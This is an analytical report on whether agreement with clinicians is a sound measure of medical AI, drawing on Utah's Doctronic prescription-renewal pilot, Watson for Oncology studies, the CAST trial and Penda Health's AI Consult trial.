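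The published examples suggest that some clinicians relied heavily on the AI's note. In the thrush case, the clinician's prescription repeats the AI's almost word for word, including "4-6 mL swished and swallowed four times daily". For the 41-year-old woman whose daughter had strep, the clinician's plan begins "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", apparently referring to the AI's plan. The judge then compared the AI's plan with a note that referred to that same plan, and recorded a match.

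The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common this was. On average, fewer than 9 percent of the distinct words in a pair of notes appeared in both. This low overlap doesn't rule out widespread reliance on the AI's notes, because a clinician who writes "see intake" can rely on the AI's note without repeating any of it.

The note could also have helped clinicians by correctly pointing out something they would have missed. Experiments can distinguish this help from anchoring by showing clinicians suggestions known to be wrong, as in the mammography study where wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists. The Doctronic study did not include such a test.

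Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect would need to be. Suppose a share *a* of plans would have matched anyway, and a share *s* of the remaining clinicians switched to the AI's plan after reading it. Then

observed agreement = a + s(1 − a)

If 90 percent of clinicians would have matched the AI anyway, 92 percent of the rest would have had to switch to produce 99.2 percent, which seems too many. If the loose definition had already brought agreement to 98 percent, only 60 percent of the rest would have had to switch. The definition therefore probably raised the figure more than anchoring did, although nobody has measured either share. Researchers could measure *a* by having clinicians write their plans before they open the AI's note.

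### The 97 mismatched diagnoses

Other features of the study may have lowered agreement. The clinicians could learn things by video that the AI had not heard, such as the daughter's strep. The judge also missed some matches because clinicians wrote vague diagnoses, such as "viral infection" where the AI wrote "viral pharyngitis".

A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes whose first diagnoses the judge had scored as different. (The 405 reported matches would leave only 95.)

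| The physician's conclusion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The AI's note was better | 35 |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 |
| Both gave the same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
| Impossible to tell | 17 |

Counting the 36 as matches would raise agreement on the first diagnosis from 81 to about 88 percent. For treatment, the judge found only four mismatches, so its mistakes can't have lowered agreement by more than 0.8 points. The features that raise agreement matter much more there.

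The score of 35 to 9 favors the AI, but it is weaker evidence than the K Health study's results. At least two adjudicators reviewed each mismatch in that study, while this reviewer worked alone and could easily recognize the AI's notes. The reviewer also judged the clinicians by what they had written, so a clinician who added two lines to the AI's note can look careless even if she thought hard about the patient.

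One of the four treatment mismatches involved a 42-year-old woman who had severe pain in her left side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI suspected kidney stones or a kidney infection and proposed urine tests, blood tests and a CT scan. The clinician recommended ibuprofen and told her to watch for blood, fever or a return of the infection. The reviewer preferred the AI's note. A phone call a week later might have shown whether she needed the tests.

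### From urgent care to renewals

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary relief from state rules. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which it published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement allows the company's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The program went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). Utah could waive only its own rules, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

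The original list of 192 drugs included mild ones such as vitamin C and melatonin, but also blood thinners and drugs for diabetes, depression and heart failure. Controlled substances are excluded.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent laboratory tests and changes in her health. If the answers raise no concern, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it sends the request to a physician.

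The agreement sets out three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's application, which is part of the agreement, cites the 81 and 99.2 percent figures as evidence of the "accuracy of our model". The study, co-written by the chief executive who signed the agreement, had stated that its findings show agreement with clinicians, not accuracy. The application also mentions that the reviewer preferred the AI in 36.1 percent of the mismatches, but omits that the reviewer preferred the clinician in 9.3 percent. The company attached the full study, so officials could read its limitations.

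Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. Medical professionals also reviewed the plan before launch, and the state removed several riskier drugs on their advice.

The urgent-care study provides little evidence about renewals. Its most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. High blood pressure was the AI's main diagnosis in only nine of the 500 visits, and diabetes is not among the diagnoses that came up more than once. In urgent care, the clinician chooses a treatment for a new problem, and a mistake often becomes obvious within days. Renewing a prescription means checking whether an existing drug and dose still suit the patient. If the patient's kidneys are slowly getting worse, the harm may take months to appear.

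The study offers some support for the pilot, because taking a history is a large part of a renewal. The AI collected histories from hundreds of patients, 53 percent of whom had at least two chronic conditions, and clinicians found those histories useful enough to build on. But the pilot's own results are much better evidence of how well the AI makes renewal decisions.

### The medical board and the state

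In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that a patient who isn't reassessed may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

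State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and they invited the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agreed. Their reply is a good answer for the first phase, when a physician can stop a bad renewal, but it doesn't show whether the later phases will be safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such designs.

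In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of "automation bias", in which clinicians trust software too much. This bias could affect the physicians who review the AI's renewals, just as anchoring may have affected the clinicians in the urgent-care study.

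The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) presents the state's best case for AI renewals. Ordinary renewals often get little thought, because a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22 percent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A patient who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets could well be safer with an AI renewal.

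The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

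State officials concede to critics that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. They recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth visit, but decided against requiring this because it would shut out some of the people with the least access to care. They also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners, and removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the pilot's drug list. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

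### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They agreed with 69 percent of the escalations and considered the others too cautious.

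If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the drug, 1,000 requests would divide roughly like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

Overall agreement is about 85 percent, well below the 99.2 percent from urgent care. The table also shows that physicians would have held back 258 requests and that the AI recommended renewing 65 of them, or one in four. In the first phase, a physician sees these requests before the pharmacy does. In the third phase, most of them would go straight to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist could still object.

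That may overstate the problem. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. At least one physician approved renewal in 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended it. Counting only the renewals that neither physician approved would reduce the 65 to about 22, and the AI would then have missed about one in ten of the requests that needed holding back. But a second physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

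The State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. OpenAI made the same comparison for its HealthBench grader, but this comparison does not show who was right. The state has started an independent evaluation, which matters because the first reviewers worked for the company whose AI they were reviewing and judged each case on the information that AI had gathered.

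About three months after launch, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. These results are encouraging, but physicians were checking every renewal, so they reflect the safety of the AI and a physician together. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

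The state welcomes the AI's overcaution for now. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would shrink the group of 87 unnecessary escalations, but it could also enlarge the group of 65. The earlier agreement rates would then come from a different version of the system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom TechTarget cites, warns that vendors may change a product significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

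### Late 2026

Originally, the whole pilot could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because a good record on allergy tablets no longer counts toward advancing blood thinners. But 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 1.2 percent. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to continue it.

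Utah has extended its AI pilots beyond Doctronic to Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's AI can write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

At first, two physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. Before physicians can switch to reviewing prescriptions after the fact, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. The second condition is more useful, because the AI could meet the first and still make a dangerous error.

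### A drug that should be stopped

The main danger in a renewal is that the patient should no longer be taking the drug. Comparing the AI with a physician will reveal this only if one of them notices. A dispensing record shows which drugs the patient collected, but according to the state's memo, it may not show that her kidney function has fallen, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month. The AI asks about recent changes, but she may not know about them or think to mention them. If the reviewing physician has only the same information, both will approve the renewal, and the mistake will count as agreement.

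Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old patient who took furosemide for swelling caused by diltiazem. Both drugs are on Utah's original list. If she requested renewals, the AI's question about side effects might reveal the swelling and lead it to escalate her case. But OpenEvidence had all the relevant facts and still attributed the swelling to her heart failure. Utah's AI and a busy reviewer could both make the same mistake, and the pilot would then record the two renewals as matches.

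The state argues that it has already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list of eligible drugs doesn't fully support this. It includes metformin, although kidney tests are relevant to that drug according to the memo. It also includes chlorthalidone, for which Doctronic is asked in the memo to have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) says that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can.

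A better agreement test would give physicians more information than the AI had. For a random sample of requests, physicians could read the patient's full record, order any overdue tests and talk to the patient, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could then count how often they would stop or change a drug that the AI had renewed.

### What the state could track

When it launched the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track refill delays, adherence, safety, patient satisfaction and costs. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns about. But the benchmarks for the three phases measure approval rates, agreement with physicians, technical success, escalations, satisfaction and speed, not patients' health.

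The state could add a few outcomes that fit the drugs on the list:

- serious bleeding and strokes among patients on blood thinners
- fainting, falls and kidney injury among patients on blood-pressure drugs
- emergency visits for low blood sugar among patients on glipizide or glimepiride
- hospital admissions and deaths in every group

It would also need a comparison group, since people who choose an AI renewal may be healthier, or have worse access to care, than those who see a doctor. Researchers could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to a telehealth physician.

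Adherence will be the easiest result to measure because pharmacies already record each refill. It is a fair test of the company's promise to prevent gaps in treatment, but it doesn't reliably show whether the treatment is still right. The 87-year-old woman would have counted as a success if she had collected her diltiazem and furosemide on time every month.

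## Is current practice the right target?

Utah compares its renewal AI with whichever physicians review the cases, but other physicians might have decided differently. In the 2010s, hospitals in several countries each compared the same AI with their own doctors, and the results show how much the choice of doctors matters.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM built it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, using American guidelines, medical journals and the hospital's expertise. The hospital's specialists scored Watson's answers to more than 550 breast cancer test cases (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*). Watson sorted the possible treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The "recommended"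 group represented the treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred.

Hospitals usually compared Watson's treatment choices with those of a tumor board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Most studies counted a match if Watson had listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration".

IBM presented agreement as evidence of Watson's value. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Watson matched a tumor board in 90 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, said the study was not designed to prove either side right or wrong, but that the 90 percent figure validated the system as useful.

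### One AI, many agreement rates

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) combined studies from China, India and South Korea in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. Doctors chose a treatment that Watson had labelled "recommended" or "for consideration" for 81.5 percent of patients. They chose a "recommended" treatment for about 53 percent.

These averages conceal very large differences. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson and give a range from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. Their own table includes an even lower result, for stomach cancer in China:

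| Patients | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|
| 24 with ovarian cancer, China | 95.8% |
| 638 with breast cancer, India | 93% |
| 200 having drug treatment after breast cancer surgery, China | 77% |
| 102 with metastatic breast cancer, China | 27.5% |
| 95 with breast cancer, South Korea | 23.2% |
| 42 with stomach cancer, China | 11.9% |

Some of these groups are so small that chance could have moved the rate by many points. But much of the variation came from differences in drug availability, insurance coverage and the guidelines doctors followed. In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, about 40 percent of the mismatches arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved.

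At one hospital in South Korea, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices for 64.2 percent of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer. Then the country's health insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, and doctors prescribed them widely. Watson still ranked older chemotherapy first, and agreement fell to 20.3 percent. The earlier, higher rate partly reflected what patients could afford.

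Oncologists at Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, also tested Watson on 31 cases. They fully agreed with its advice in about a third and thought it seriously flawed in another third. They objected that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, some of which European doctors disregard.

Even within the United States, Watson's recommendations may have reflected the habits of Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that trained it. McNamara and colleagues asked three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey to choose treatments without seeing Watson's advice. The one who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose a treatment that Watson labeled "recommended" in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the other two. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with Watson having learned that hospital's preferences.

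The New Jersey team also tested ten oncologists who did not specialize in breast cancer. They chose a treatment from Watson's first two groups in 75.5 percent of cases before seeing its advice and in 95.3 percent afterwards. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, call this an improvement. But they scored the doctors against Watson's own list, so anyone who followed its advice would have scored higher. The specialists, though, chose from that list in 87.9 percent of cases without seeing it, so the other oncologists had probably moved closer to specialist practice. The study can't show whether this would have helped patients.

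A hospital can also raise agreement by asking the company to change the AI. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, compared Watson with a tumor board in Shanghai and told Watson's developers why the two disagreed. For example, the doctors rarely gave chemotherapy after surgery to patients over 80, and asked that Watson stop recommending it for that age group. The developers made this change and several others, and agreement rose in most treatment groups.

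The changes to Watson raise the agreement rate whether or not they benefit patients. Some, such as adding a genetic test that helps doctors choose treatment, probably improved it. The rule about patients over 80 is harder to judge, because chemotherapy can do more harm than good in a frail patient, but some 82-year-olds are fit enough to benefit.

### Longer survival in Qingdao

Unlike most Watson studies, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, looked at how long patients lived. After excluding 63 patients whose cases Watson did not cover, they studied 235 people with stomach cancer whose treatment a tumor board in Qingdao, China, had chosen between 2016 and 2018. Two senior physicians who did not know which treatments the patients had received entered the records into Watson.

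The board's choice was in Watson's first two groups for 128 of the 235 patients, or 54.5 percent. Another 55 had received SOX, a combination of the drugs S-1 and oxaliplatin, which Watson did not include. SOX was a standard treatment in China, and earlier studies had found it about as safe and effective as a similar combination that Watson did offer. If IBM had added this one treatment, agreement would have risen to 183 of 235, or 77.9 percent.

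The 128 patients whose treatment matched lived for 30.0 months on average, and the other 107 for 16.4 months. Tian and colleagues also give a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in two groups die. A ratio of 0.312 means that at any given time the matched patients were dying at about a third of the rate of the others. After adjustment for the stage of the cancer and two features of the tumor, the ratio was 0.374, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.220 to 0.634. (The abstract presents 0.312 as the adjusted figure, but the results table shows that it is the unadjusted one. Wu and colleagues' review repeats the mistake.)

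Tian and colleagues conclude that their results support the safety and effectiveness of using AI. But Watson had no influence on anyone's treatment, because the researchers consulted it after the tumor board had made every decision. At best, the comparison could show that treatments on Watson's list worked better than the others the board used.

It doesn't show even that, because the two groups were different to begin with:

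| | Treatment matched (128 patients) | Treatment did not match (107 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II cancer | 21% | 8% |
| Stage IV cancer | 29% | 37% |
| Most extensive spread to lymph nodes | 38% | 52% |
| Aged 70 or over | 33% | 24% |

The matched patients were somewhat older, but their cancers tended to be less advanced. The paper reports no significant differences between the groups, but a study of this size can easily miss differences that matter, and the difference in stage was borderline significant. The adjusted hazard ratio accounts for stage, but not for everything a tumor board considers, such as the patient's fitness or whether earlier treatment has failed.

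The patients who received SOX, just over half of the unmatched group, give another reason for doubt. If SOX works as well as the treatments on Watson's list and these patients were otherwise similar to the matched group, they should also have lived for about 30 months. The other 52 patients would then have had to live for only about two months on average to bring the group's average down to 16.4 months. It is much more likely that the unmatched patients were sicker in ways the adjustment did not capture.

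The Shanghai study found a similar survival gap, which Aikemu and colleagues interpret more cautiously. They think more severe disease and older age probably explain much of it. Wu and colleagues also warn that confounding may account for the survival differences in these studies.

### Tumor boards after Watson

Watson for Oncology did not become a standard part of cancer care. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for the health news site STAT that, according to internal IBM documents, Watson had made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations because it was trained mostly on invented patients. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

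Researchers have since tested large language models in much the same way. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies, most with 100 patients or fewer. In one, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with a breast cancer board 16 percent of the time. In another, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agreed with a prostate cancer board 93 percent of the time. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Wu and colleagues call agreement "a limited surrogate for clinical value" and want future studies to measure complications, recurrence and survival.

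ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a 2026 study that still used agreement as its main measure. ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5) and a tumor board in Hyderabad, India, separately considered 106 patients. Their answers to the main clinical question matched fully in 54.7 percent of cases, partly in 33 percent and not at all in 12.3 percent.

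Unlike most of the Watson studies, this one also included a judgment of whose advice was preferable when the AI and the board partly agreed. The AI's was preferable in 19.8 percent of all cases and the board's in 13.2 percent. This is a step toward adjudication, but the difference is only seven patients.

### Recommended care that patients don't get

Hospitals in different countries can disagree for good reasons, since they have different drugs and patients. But doctors also often leave out care that experts in their own country recommend. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn and colleagues, 2003) checked the medical records of adults in 12 metropolitan areas against 439 measures of good care. The patients had received 54.9 percent of recommended care, with rates ranging from 78.7 percent for cataracts to 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence. Similar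 Australian studies found rates of 57 percent for adults in 2012 and about 60 percent for children in 2018.

These are process measures, and they depend on what doctors write down. A doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking but doesn't record it may appear not to have given that advice. Care may also have improved since. Even so, the gap is so large that poor record-keeping probably doesn't explain all of it.

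Suppose the recommended care was right for every patient in the American study. An AI that always chose it would have agreed with the doctors only about 55 percent of the time. By the formula linking agreement to accuracy, an AI that agreed with them 95 percent of the time could have chosen the recommended care in at most 60 percent of cases. So a developer who aimed for high agreement would have built a system that left out much of the recommended care that the doctors left out.

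Omissions were much more common than unnecessary care in the American study. Computers are well suited to catching many omissions, such as an overdue blood test.

Doctors may even fall short of their own hospital's usual practice. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues compared the treatments patients had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok with those Watson recommended. The two treatments were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson. They called a treatment acceptable if it complied with the hospital's own practice.

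| The panel's judgment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel therefore rejected the doctors' treatment in 47 of the 313 pairs (15 percent) and Watson's in 75 (24 percent). Watson might be expected to do worse when local practice is the standard, but the doctors had also departed from that standard.

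In one of the 28 pairs where neither treatment was acceptable, the panel considered both out of date for a patient with stage III rectal cancer. The panel did not review pairs with identical treatments, some of which may also have been outdated. Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, acknowledge that decisions in practice are not always optimal, which is partly why such systems are built.

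### The cardiologists before CAST

Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the 1980s, cardiologists often prescribed encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats. Patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats, so cardiologists wrongly inferred that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this belief. The researchers first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who had responded to take either the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent).

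Imagine that researchers had tested two AIs in 1988 on 1,000 patients like those in CAST, and that cardiologists would have prescribed one of the drugs to 800 of them. The first AI copies the cardiologists exactly. The second never prescribes either drug. If the death rates from CAST applied to these patients, the results would have been roughly:

| | Agreement with cardiologists | Deaths in ten months |
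|---|---|---|
| AI that copies the cardiologists | 100% | 74 |
| AI that never prescribes the drugs | 20% | 35 |

Twice as many patients would have died under the AI with the perfect score. Adjudication would probably not have helped, because a panel of cardiologists would have held the same belief about extra heartbeats. A study that used extra beats as a surrogate endpoint would also have favored the same AI. Even a comparison of death rates in old records could have misled researchers, since doctors might have given the drugs to patients they thought were in more danger.

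Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), there was no good evidence that the antiarrhythmic drugs cardiologists prescribed after heart attacks prevented deaths. An AI that matched the cardiologists would have repeated their mistake of prescribing them. Supporters of matching clinicians argue that the evidence behind a treatment also supports an AI that copies it, but this applies only to treatments that have such evidence.

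CAST is an extreme case, but other trials have also overturned common treatments. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice. In 146 of the 363 (40 percent), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

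### Pain that radiologists did not see

Training an AI on doctors' judgments can build their blind spots into it. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends predicting outcomes such as death or reported pain wherever possible. Its main example is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues.

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for arthritis. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades may miss something in the knee. The standard grading system is decades old, and its developers based it on white British patients.

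Pierson and colleagues used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in the X-rayed knee, without using the radiologists' grades. They then tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays they had not used in training.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9 percent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network explained 43 percent. This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out. (*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says that the model eliminated the racial disparities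 in X-ray assessment, but more than half of the pain gap remained unexplained.)

If the researchers had scored the network by its agreement with radiologists, they would have counted its most useful predictions as mistakes. Using the network's score could also affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Pierson and colleagues estimated that replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 percent.

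Neural networks can recognize a patient's race from medical scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* points out, so the network might have produced this result by learning to recognize Black patients and predicting more pain for them. Pierson and colleagues checked for this and found that the network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group.

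Stronger evidence comes from a network trained without any Black patients. It could not learn that Black patients report more pain, but it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, so at least part of the result must come from signs of pain in the knee. Networks trained on the same number of X-rays from a mixed group explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. Some of the extra benefit from including Black patients could still come from recognizing race.

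The network accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for radiologists' grades. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used, and they did not test whether surgery would help the patients it would newly make eligible. Reported pain is a better target than a radiologist's grade for finding knees that hurt, but choosing a treatment requires evidence about what happens after treatment.

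### When doctors are right to differ

Supporters of matching current practice can reply that guidelines are also a poor target, and that doctors often have good reasons to depart from them. Wu and colleagues found that old age, other illnesses and patients' preferences were common reasons for disagreement between AI systems and tumor boards. For thyroid cancer, Watson often recommended removing the whole gland when doctors removed only part of it because the patient's risk was low. An AI that always followed guidelines would treat some frail patients too aggressively.

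Guidelines also have gaps. In a Dutch study of Oncoguide, an AI that follows colorectal cancer guidelines, 92 percent of the mismatches were cases for which the guidelines had no recommendation. Guidelines can also go out of date. Kaul and Khurshid describe a treatment plan that OpenEvidence, the AI service that cites guidelines, wrote for a Mayo Clinic patient. The plan followed 2018 guidelines that relied on a widely available laboratory measurement, and did not use more precise results in the patient's record. Doctors are expected to weigh newer evidence and resolve such conflicts themselves.

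However, researchers can't assume that a doctor who departs from advice has a good reason. The New Jersey study included an 85-year-old woman whose breast cancer had spread to several lymph nodes. Watson recommended hormone treatment, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. They may have been right, but their choice doesn't fit the usual explanation that doctors choose gentler treatments for older patients.

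The proportion of all medical practice that is wrong is also probably much lower than the 40 percent in Prasad and colleagues' study of medical reversals. That figure covers only practices that researchers chose to test and whose results one leading journal chose to publish. Researchers rarely run trials of treatments that nobody doubts, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results. Even among the tested practices, trials confirmed nearly as many as they overturned.

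A better target alone would not have let an AI avoid the mistake before CAST, because nobody had reliable data on whether the drugs prevented deaths. An AI could have flagged the weak evidence, as a careful doctor could, but it could not have detected that the drugs were killing people. Cardiologists themselves helped run the trial that corrected the error. An AI kept up to date with current practice would reflect such corrections, but one trained on old records might continue to recommend the drugs, just as Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy in South Korea.

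Current practice is therefore a reasonable starting point for treatments that good trials support, as long as researchers find out why the AI and the doctors differ. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, Watson agreed with the doctors 56 percent of the time, and the researchers asked the doctors to explain the mismatches. According to Wu and colleagues, the reasons were:

| Doctors' reason for the mismatch | Share |
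|---|---|
| Their clinical judgment differed from Watson's | 48% |
| Watson's advice was inconsistent with US guidelines | 33% |
| Watson's recommended treatment was not available in China | 11% |
| The doctors' treatment was not available in Watson | 8% |

Anyone could check the second reason against the guidelines, and IBM could have removed the last two by adapting Watson to China. But in nearly half of the mismatches, the doctors disagreed that Watson's recommendation was best for the patient.

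## Do better-rated decisions lead to healthier patients?

A panel of experts can judge which of two treatment plans is better, but its judgment doesn't show that patients on the plan it prefers end up healthier. Researchers rarely measure both expert ratings and patients' health for the same AI. They have measured both for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi.

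Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. When the officer finishes typing a diagnosis or prescription, the record system sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines. A green mark means the model found no problems, and a yellow mark comes with advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up and the officer has to acknowledge it, but she still makes the decision.

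In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda first tested this version of the tool between January and April 2025, by giving access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

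OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who did not.

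The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them rated the same visit in about a quarter of the sample, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.260 for errors in the history, 0.232 for diagnosis and 0.223 for treatment. Such low agreement casts doubt on the total number of errors, but less on the comparison between the groups. Since the raters did not know who had used AI, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

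Averaging scores across raters does not remove a preference that most of them share. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If physicians tend to give fuller notes better scores, some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better decisions.

Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit. About 60 percent of patients did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

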